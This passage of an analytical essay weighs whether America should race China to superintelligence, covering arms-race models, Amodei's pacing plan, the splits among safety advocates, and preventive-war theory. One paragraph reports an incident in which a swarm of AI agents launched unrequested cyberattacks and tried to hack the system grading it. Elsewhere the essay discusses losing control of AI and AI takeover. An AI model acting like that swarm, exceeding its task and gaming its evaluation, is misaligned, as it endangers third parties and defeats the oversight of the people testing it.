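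Katzke and Futerman make a more cautious argument that doesn't depend on a particular estimate of the risk. Supporters of racing believe that superintelligence could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces. If they are right, losing control of it would be a disaster on the same scale for the country that built it. Loss of control should also become more likely, because a decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap in capability. Other countries could keep up with gradual improvement. During such a leap, methods that controlled one system might fail on a far stronger successor, and developers would have little time to find new ones. The winner is therefore most likely to lose control when winning would bring the most power.

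Even success at alignment wouldn't remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI could take over, people could misuse aligned AI to seize power, or a rival could start a preventive war. Rapid change could break down one part of society after another, or competitive pressure could lead people to hand over power to AI little by little until they had none left. Alignment directly addresses only the takeover by misaligned AI. The other dangers call for laws, agreements and institutions, which need time and public debate that a race leaves little room for.

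### What racing does to safety research

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing undermines the safety research that its supporters often say will make the race survivable. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why racing makes this research less useful. In the model, a developer is safe as long as the most capable AI it has built is less capable than the most capable AI it could handle safely. Much of safety research consists of tests and forecasts that warn when a developer is about to reach that limit. The warning helps only a developer that can stop, and a developer that stops during a race falls behind.

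A race also gives researchers less time with each generation of AI. If it makes development twice as fast, developers replace each system after half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work. This partly answers the claim that safety research needs advanced models. A race produces those models sooner, but leaves less time to learn from them before more capable ones replace them.

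Aschenbrenner could reply that he plans to use part of the lead for a pause, so the objection applies to his plan only if the leader won't pause. Rendall and colleagues suspect that it won't, because the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment. A later administration could choose differently.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might affect safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

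A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of precautions, *s*, that serves it best given what the others choose. If no team knows how capable it or any other team is, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

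When μ = 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. The formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not predictions about real AI projects. The danger increases with more teams, more enmity, and more information about rivals. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid. The result that Ding cites, in which extra teams sometimes reduce the danger, comes from another version of the model.

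When each team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, *s*, so its chance of success would be at most *s* − Δ. If it let the leader win, its expected value would be *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stops competing when *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can take precautions up to that level and still win, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

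This result supports Aschenbrenner's and Anthropic's arguments, because a wider lead makes the leader safer. At the highest level of enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent with a lead of 0.2 and 40 percent with a lead of 0.6.

The model supports racing less than it seems to, though. It assumes each team's capability is fixed, so a team can speed up only by dropping precautions. A country that widened its lead by slowing its rival, for example with export controls, would get the benefit without dropping precautions. The formula also divides the lead by enmity, so a policy that doubled both America's lead and the hostility between the two countries would make America no safer. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and Amodei's plan to isolate adversaries seems likely to increase it.

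### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

The case for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Opponents of racing think these payoffs are wrong. Katzke and Futerman argue that the countries are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by changing the original payoffs in three steps. The table shows how a country scores in each situation.

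| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Also doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Also counting the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Counting the risks makes a race worse for both countries, but doesn't get them out of the prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about domination don't quite get them out either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then "no longer the dominant strategy", because a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. But it still does better by racing if its rival races, so it has something to gain by racing and nothing to lose. Holding back becomes the better response to a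 rival that holds back only when they add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence.

The case against racing is stronger when it also counts the risks to a country that races alone. That country might still lose control of its AI or provoke an attack, so racing alone should score lower too. Katzke and Futerman take this into account, which is why they rank racing alone so far below mutual restraint.

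In a trust dilemma, a country does better by holding back only if its rival is likely enough to do the same. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then in Katzke and Futerman's table a country can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one in nine, or above one in three with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers. The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes, so neither threshold is an estimate. But the calculation shows why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work with imperfect verification. The worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each side needs to be that the other is complying.

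In both versions, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that this might change because human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between the two countries were likely enough to cause extinction, each would do better to hold back even if the other raced. Tegmark goes further in describing a "suicide race", since he expects disaster even if only one country races.

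### Supporters may want only a modest lead

Katzke and Futerman accept that someone can want America to stay ahead without wanting it to dominate the world. They describe the main view in Washington in 2024 as a wish to keep a general technological advantage over China, and say that this need not involve a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also define racing to exclude anyone who doesn't expect AI to give a decisive strategic advantage. Without such an advantage, losing is less frightening, because the losers can catch up or join forces against the winner.

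The Manhattan Trap argument therefore applies to only some of the policies that keep America ahead. These include the best-known ones, because Amodei, Anthropic and Aschenbrenner all want an overwhelming advantage.

The argument about time for safety work requires only a lead long enough for a pause, not one long enough to overcome China's nuclear deterrent. If the longer lead takes much more time to build, the United States could have time to pause without threatening China's survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think that it does. A country at level 30 of AI capability might dominate one at level 15 but have no such power over one at level 29. Each improvement may also take more resources than the last, and rivals can copy or steal much of what the leader achieves.

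An intelligence explosion could remove that safe middle ground. If AI made years of progress in a few months, a six-month lead might be enough for both a safety pause and a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner expects such an explosion, so he would struggle to defend his plan as a request for a modest lead. People who expect slower progress can use that defense more easily, but they also have less to fear from a Chinese lead and so less reason to race.

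China would also have to believe that the lead was modest. To Chinese leaders, an American effort to stay six months ahead could look much like an attempt to gain control of the world, especially when prominent supporters are calling for military superiority. The danger of an attack depends on what those leaders believe, so it could be high even if AI can't do enough to make winning worthwhile. In the worst case for racing, both countries risk war because they wrongly expect AI to give the winner a decisive advantage.

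In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, considers how an AI race between the United States and China could turn out. If neither country gained a clear advantage, the result might resemble the Cold War, with proxy wars and displays of force between two powers armed with better weapons. If the United States gained an advantage, but not a decisive one, it would have to decide how to use that lead before China caught up. Mateusz doubts that the United States would strike, since it attacked neither Moscow in the 1950s nor Pyongyang in the early 2000s to preserve a nuclear lead. A cyberattack would also be difficult. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and China has far more technical staff than Iran. Mateusz concludes that racing for a lead is pointless if the United States wouldn't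 use it.

That conclusion is too strong. A country can benefit from military strength without attacking anyone, and Anthropic wants an advantage partly to deter attacks and bargain from strength. Mateusz's objection is more convincing against the hope that American values will shape the whole future. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but it couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

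### One side's restraint may not stop the other

The hardest problem for the critics is that China might race whatever America does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. If America raced, Chinese leaders would have a reason to fear domination and to doubt that restraint was possible. A country that holds back can also try to dissuade its rival from racing through deterrence or an agreement.

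RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. Its mathematical model compares the perceived benefits of moving first with the perceived risks, including uncontrolled AI and escalation to war, and suggests that countries will continue to have an incentive to accelerate.

This doesn't directly contradict the critics, because RAND's model uses risks as decision-makers perceive them, while Katzke and Futerman describe what rational, well-informed governments would do. Tegmark thinks leaders in both countries haven't understood the danger, and blames misleading claims that developers will learn to control AGI in time. Governments might therefore race today but prefer restraint if their beliefs changed. The critics' hopes depend on that change coming before the race is too far along to stop.

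*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how a government could knowingly risk losing control of superintelligence. In the example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider being dominated by China as bad as China losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would build it. Katzke and Futerman contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. Compton was discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere.

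The example leaves out the risk of war and treats China's choice as fixed. If building superintelligence also brought a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total danger would be above 20 percent and American leaders should hold back. Even with no risk of war, they should hold back if doing so cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to 5. But if war was unlikely and restraint did little to change China's choice, they would have reason to go ahead. The critics have shown that supporters of racing often leave these effects out, but not how large the effects are.

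Some safety measures would help even if China did race. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share what they learn about alignment, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing alignment methods would be a greater sacrifice, because an AI system that reliably does what its developers want is more useful to an army as well as safer for everyone.

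## Keeping a lead while slowing down, and how opinion shifted after 2023

The middle position between racing and holding back is for democracies to keep their lead over China while slowing their own most advanced AI and seeking an agreement that would slow China too. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 with a second part on 30 November, is the fullest statement of this position. Amodei had proposed the entente strategy two years earlier.

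In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* still presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies behind export controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By September he also wanted talks with Beijing.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" when campaigners first called for one in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people well. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. Supporters of a lead had long argued for saving it until AI was worth studying, and Amodei now says that time has come.

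Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. First, AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, and he fears that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading it. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable one could take over the entire internet.

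He believes that an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, would greatly reduce the danger. He doesn't propose to stop training models. Companies would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives a team of outsiders roughly the access that an employee has. The team, which might come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments and reports incidents. Anthropic has committed to this step whatever its competitors do.
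2. Coordination among democracies. Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the plan into principles for American legislation. The most concrete is a speed limit, under which a company that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

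He still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he said in December he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if he doubts that anyone can arrange such a freeze soon.

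### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei's plan depends on limiting how much democracies slow down. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he says the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. A larger slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants to use America's lead to allow more time for safety work, and he wants export controls to extend that time. He asks Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to close the loopholes that Anthropic had listed in May. He predicts these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

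A simple sum shows how much Amodei needs the controls to delay China. America's new lead equals its old lead, plus the delay that the controls impose on China, minus the delay that America accepts. Suppose the old lead is six months and America slows down by a year, the lower end of what he hopes for. America stays ahead only if the controls delay China by more than six months, and it keeps its full lead only if they delay China by at least a year. If America slows down by two years, it needs a delay of more than 18 months to stay ahead and at least two years to keep its full lead. Real delays wouldn't add up so neatly. Chinese companies learn from American models, for instance, so a slowdown in America would probably slow them too.

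Amodei expects the controls to widen the lead over three to five years, but he fears a dangerous swarm could emerge within one. Blocking distillation might help sooner than withholding chipmaking equipment, but most of the time for safety work in the first year would still have to come from the lead America already has.

The measures he has proposed so far would fit within a lead of several months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates their effects with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. If a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay these milestones by about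 two and four weeks respectively, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress. Delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks would gain only two or three days. These estimates are medians from wide ranges, but they fall well short of a year or two. For that much time, America would need much more effective controls, or an agreement.

### Bargaining power or containment

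China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as reported in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the same newspaper that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that pacing AI worldwide needs China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over China.

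The West can try to keep its lead in AI while seeking an agreement with China to slow down. Countries often negotiate with rivals while arming against them, and pressure can persuade a rival to negotiate. But pressure gives bargaining power only if the other side can end it by making a concession. If China would face the same export controls whether or not it signed an agreement, the controls give it no reason to sign.

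Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, see the restrictions as a means to an agreement. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries. Amodei writes of pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls protects the lead during the talks, but it also rules out the concession Beijing probably wants most.

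Beijing would raise the same objection to a global freeze. If both countries stopped where they are, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the freeze lasted. China might prefer a common ceiling that it was free to catch up to, but America would then lose its lead. So people who hold the middle position may eventually have to choose between the lead and the agreement. They could reasonably choose the agreement, because a lead matters much less if neither side can build superintelligence.

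So far there is little evidence about how the controls affect talks. In his second essay, Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which came out of the September summit. The existing controls had not prevented this cooperation, but Washington had also been relaxing them. In January 2026 it moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which Amodei compared to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The hotline therefore shows little about how Beijing would respond to the stricter controls he wants. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as pulled between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and concludes that a middle course is most likely.

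Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". Shultz replies that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China care less about losing control of AI, and that American companies are plainly not preventing the risks. The second point is hard to answer, since the incident that convinced Amodei to slow down happened at an American company. Chinese laboratories do publish fewer safety tests, but that is as much a reason to want them in an agreement as to want them behind in AI development.

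### Too slow for some, too fast for others

President Trump dismissed the September proposal within days and said that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The Chinese experts quoted in the article saw little difference between the two American camps, because both want to preserve the lead over China.

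Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win the AI race in two ways: by reaching superintelligence first, or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Companies can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, so rules that require someone to stay in charge of each model would discourage American companies from releasing open models. Users downloaded Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, three billion times in six months. Discouraging American open models is a real drawback of the plan, since Anthropic itself fears that cheap Chinese AI will spread through poorer countries. But Leavy assumes that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins, which people who fear AI takeover deny.

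Others on the same side reject even the third step. In July, two months before the essay, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) opposed all negotiated limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They started from the fact that AI could greatly amplify a state's power.

Amodei would put pressure on China from the start. Critics who want a longer slowdown think this is the wrong order. Lifland would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing while working to slow China down.

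Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks that careful choices can make the risks "very small" and that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks alignment needs many years, far more than any lead America has. The lead and export controls together might provide almost enough time if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right they can't, and an agreement with China becomes essential. Neither can point to a tested method for aligning superintelligence, so it seems unwise to plan on the shorter estimate.

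Lifland's plan also has a risk. A pause might convince Beijing that America is serious, or it might give Chinese companies a chance to catch up while their government drags out the talks. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is very worried about losing control of it, takes a position between the two in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He supports the three export-control bills that Amodei endorses and agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, and notes that the company encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence even as it encourages them to be careful.

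### How longtermists and safety researchers divided

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. Two months later, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined many supporters of the pause in signing a one-sentence statement that AI carried a risk of extinction. The signatories already disagreed about whether to pause, but they could still agree publicly about the danger.

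China soon became part of the disagreement. Effective altruists held a panel on US–China relations at a conference in Boston on 27–29 October 2023, a year after the United States introduced its broad chip controls. *The US-China Relationship and Catastrophic Risk (EAG Boston transcript)* (EA Global, 2024) records the discussion. Matthew Gentzel, who helped to run a nuclear policy fund at Longview Philanthropy, chaired the panel. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment and Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security discussed topics including the chip controls and how to balance competition with cooperation.

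Zhao thought the risk of catastrophe was growing. Each side was preparing for the worst, and the two countries' ties in trade, technology and even among policy experts were weakening. As a result, he said, people were neglecting long-term risks to humanity. China was expanding its nuclear arsenal and showing interest in the ability to launch as soon as it detected an attack, which would end decades of keeping its weapons at low readiness. So a year before Amodei proposed the entente strategy, longtermists had already heard the argument that rivalry itself endangers the future.

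Some effective altruists made the same argument online. One complained on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that technology leaders had turned hawkish, and urged others to work for collaboration. A reply warned that public criticism of China could get the movement banned there and endanger its members. If others shared this concern, the public record may leave out much of the debate.

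The split became open in October 2024, when Tegmark called Amodei's entente strategy a suicide race. A year later he divided the AI safety community into two camps. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think superintelligence is inevitable and would rather their own company or country built it first. The other doesn't want a race at all. Tegmark linked the first camp to voluntary commitments by companies and the second to binding safety standards like those for medicines. As a test, he used an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. He said he had offered it to the head of every leading American AI company and that none had signed.

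On the EA Forum, one member concluded with dismay that most of effective altruism, or at least most of its money and influence, was in the racing camp, and said he no longer really thought of himself as an effective altruist. Another answered with a poll of 39 forum users. In it, 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 percent wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21 percent wanted one if AI reached a particular threshold. Only two people, or 5 percent, wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. The first member replied that the poll included no large donors and nobody from the main organisations. A poll of 39 volunteers can't settle much, but both members could be right, since most of the movement's money could support racing even if most of its members don't.

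Amodei wants American companies to stay ahead, as the first camp does, but he also wants binding law that would, among other things, let the government block a model, so his plan doesn't fit neatly into either camp. Altman and Musk endorsed the September essay, which appeared four days after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, posted widely read warnings that AI development was accelerating dangerously.

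By autumn the argument had moved to whether people worried about safety should work at these companies at all. On 8 October 2026 Bengio published the appeal *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" depends on these people staying. He argues that candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then copy it. If safety-minded people refused to work for any leading company, they would put pressure on all of them, but they would also leave less worried people to build the models.

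### Who paid for the research behind the chip controls

Longtermist donors influenced American chip policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* identifies "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through the computing power it needs, as one of two main sources of the current controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the early research on compute governance. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET researchers recommended restricting exports of chipmaking equipment well before the controls of October 2022.

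Some of the center's staff went on to advise the government. Jason Matheny, its first director, joined the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND the next year. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow at the center, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House and then moved to Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that compute was the most important resource for keeping America ahead.

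Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with AI expertise in congressional offices and federal agencies. After Politico drew attention to this network in October 2023, critics accused the network of steering Washington towards distant risks and towards rules that suited the leading AI companies. Horizon says it is nonpartisan and takes no policy positions. Open Philanthropy published its grants, which helps make the connections easy to trace.

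The money helped develop the idea and train people who could carry it out, but that doesn't mean longtermists caused the controls. The first Trump administration was already pressing the Netherlands in 2019 to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Both administrations had ordinary military and economic reasons to act, and might well have adopted similar controls without any longtermists involved.

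Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which benefits when Chinese competitors lack chips. He has since moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle so that he wouldn't profit personally. The founding grant to CSET can't have been meant to protect Anthropic, which didn't exist until 2021, but later grants and advice are more open to that suspicion.

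Anthropic's interest is much plainer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his proposals would help Anthropic. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wants to protect his company from Chinese open models. A paper from Fudan University made a similar point about his June proposals.

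Karpf's most useful criticism is that the embedded evaluators lack the legal backing of bank supervisors, who can work inside banks because the law puts them there and provides for heavy fines. The evaluators work at Anthropic with its permission, for a fraction of what its employees earn, and might hope for a job there or find themselves outmatched. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this by calling for a law that would require embedded evaluators at every leading company, along with testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Congress would still have to decide who pays the evaluators.

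None of this shows whether the controls would slow China or lead to war. Nvidia makes money from the opposite policy, and Chinese researchers who speak to a state newspaper have their own reasons to oppose the controls, but neither fact makes the controls a good idea. Interests matter most when outsiders must take a company's word, such as on how much its Chinese competitors gain from distillation, and less on chip production, which independent analysts can estimate.

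A better test of Amodei's sincerity is what his company will give up. If every American company were required to wait 60 to 90 days, Anthropic would largely keep its place among them. It would lose some of its lead if it waited alone, and so far it has offered to try that for 14 days.

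## Would a rival attack to stop an AI project?

Even if America slowed its AI development, as Amodei now wants, China would still face a rival determined to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman fear that a country in China's position would attack before its rival's lead became decisive. Political scientists have a theory of when states launch such attacks, and governments have several times faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons.

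### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

War is so destructive that two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer. If they can guess how a war would end, they can agree on roughly that outcome without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found two convincing reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this: they hide information from each other, or nobody can enforce the promises they make.

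Leaders know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan was too weak to attack. The Japanese knew their army was stronger than the Russians thought, but the Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and proving it might have revealed their war plan. AI laboratories also keep their best models secret, and a government that revealed them to prove its strength would help its rival copy them or defend against them.

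Promises fail because nothing will make a rising state keep its word later, which is known as the commitment problem. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. The weakening state may do so even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side can dictate terms. In 1914 German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't credibly promise not to. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk war.

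Only one country can have a decisive strategic advantage in AI. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that can't be divided are really commitment problems too, and that fits AI. America could share the wealth from superintelligence with China, but China would have no way to make it keep sharing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before any country has built it.

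### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 today and 9 over all later years. One state is declining and would win a war with probability 0.5 now but only 0.1 later. The winner takes the whole prize from then on, and a war does 0.5 worth of damage to the declining state whenever it happens.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the whole of today's prize, worth 1. Later the rival has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4, so the declining state fights.

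Both states lose by this. If the war also costs the rising state 0.5, each of them expects 4.5 from it, while an even split of the prize for ever would give each of them 5. The declining state can't accept that split because its rival would break the agreement as soon as it was strong enough. Any one of three changes would keep the peace:

1. War costs much more. Once the cost is above 0.9, the declining state would gain nothing by fighting later, so its rival could leave it nothing. Peace is then worth only today's 1. Fighting now is worth 5 minus the cost of the war, so the state keeps the peace only if the war costs it more than 4.
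2. The rival makes a promise that the declining state believes. If the rival promises a share *s* of the later prize, peace is worth up to 1 + 9*s*. That is better than 4.5 if *s* is above about 39 percent.
3. The shift in power may never happen. Without it, the declining state could still get 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 = 4 later. If the shift has probability *q*, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.4*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 5 − 3.6*q*. That is better than 4.5 if *q* is below about 14 percent.

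In Fearon's own model the states divide a new prize in every period, without end. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ in every later period. War costs the declining state *c*, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much each period matters to it compared with the one before. As long as a threat of war would still win it something later, it attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

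The more a government cares about the future, the closer δ is to 1 and the smaller the right-hand side becomes. A government that plans generations ahead and believes a rival's AI lead would be permanent might therefore accept a very destructive war to prevent that lead.

### Would an attack cost too much?

China would lose more in a nuclear war with the United States than it could hope to gain, but it could start with something much smaller, such as a cyberattack or a missile strike on a few data centres. To weigh the possible harm against the gain, its leaders would have to judge how likely a small attack was to grow into a nuclear war.

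Suppose, in the same invented units, that a limited attack would bring the rival a loss of 0.5 and a nuclear war would add a further 20. The expected loss rises above 4 only if the chance of escalation is above 17.5 percent, so a leader who put that chance at 10 percent would attack, and one who put it at 25 percent would not. Nobody can estimate the chance well enough to say which leader is right, which is why Katzke and Futerman's claim that a rival might risk a limited attack is hard to confirm or refute.

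The attacker also has to weigh the losses from war against what it would lose by waiting. In the example, the declining state ends up almost helpless. If its later chance of winning fell only to 0.45, peace would be worth up to 4.55, so the state would have no reason to fight. Whether China would be almost helpless depends mostly on whether AI could defeat its nuclear weapons.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

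In a 2025 essay for Perry World House, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but no great power can safely invade it, because it could use nuclear weapons to destroy cities without first defeating an army. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can bid higher. On this view, China would not need to match American AI to resist a demand that threatened its survival.

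To escape this, a country would have to destroy nearly all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or intercept nearly all those the enemy launched. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think AI might make this possible by finding submarines and mobile launchers. Fearon objects that finding them is only one part of a huge operation. The attacker would have to hit submarines, launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against a real enemy. For example, if an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the whole attack would succeed only 37 percent of the time.

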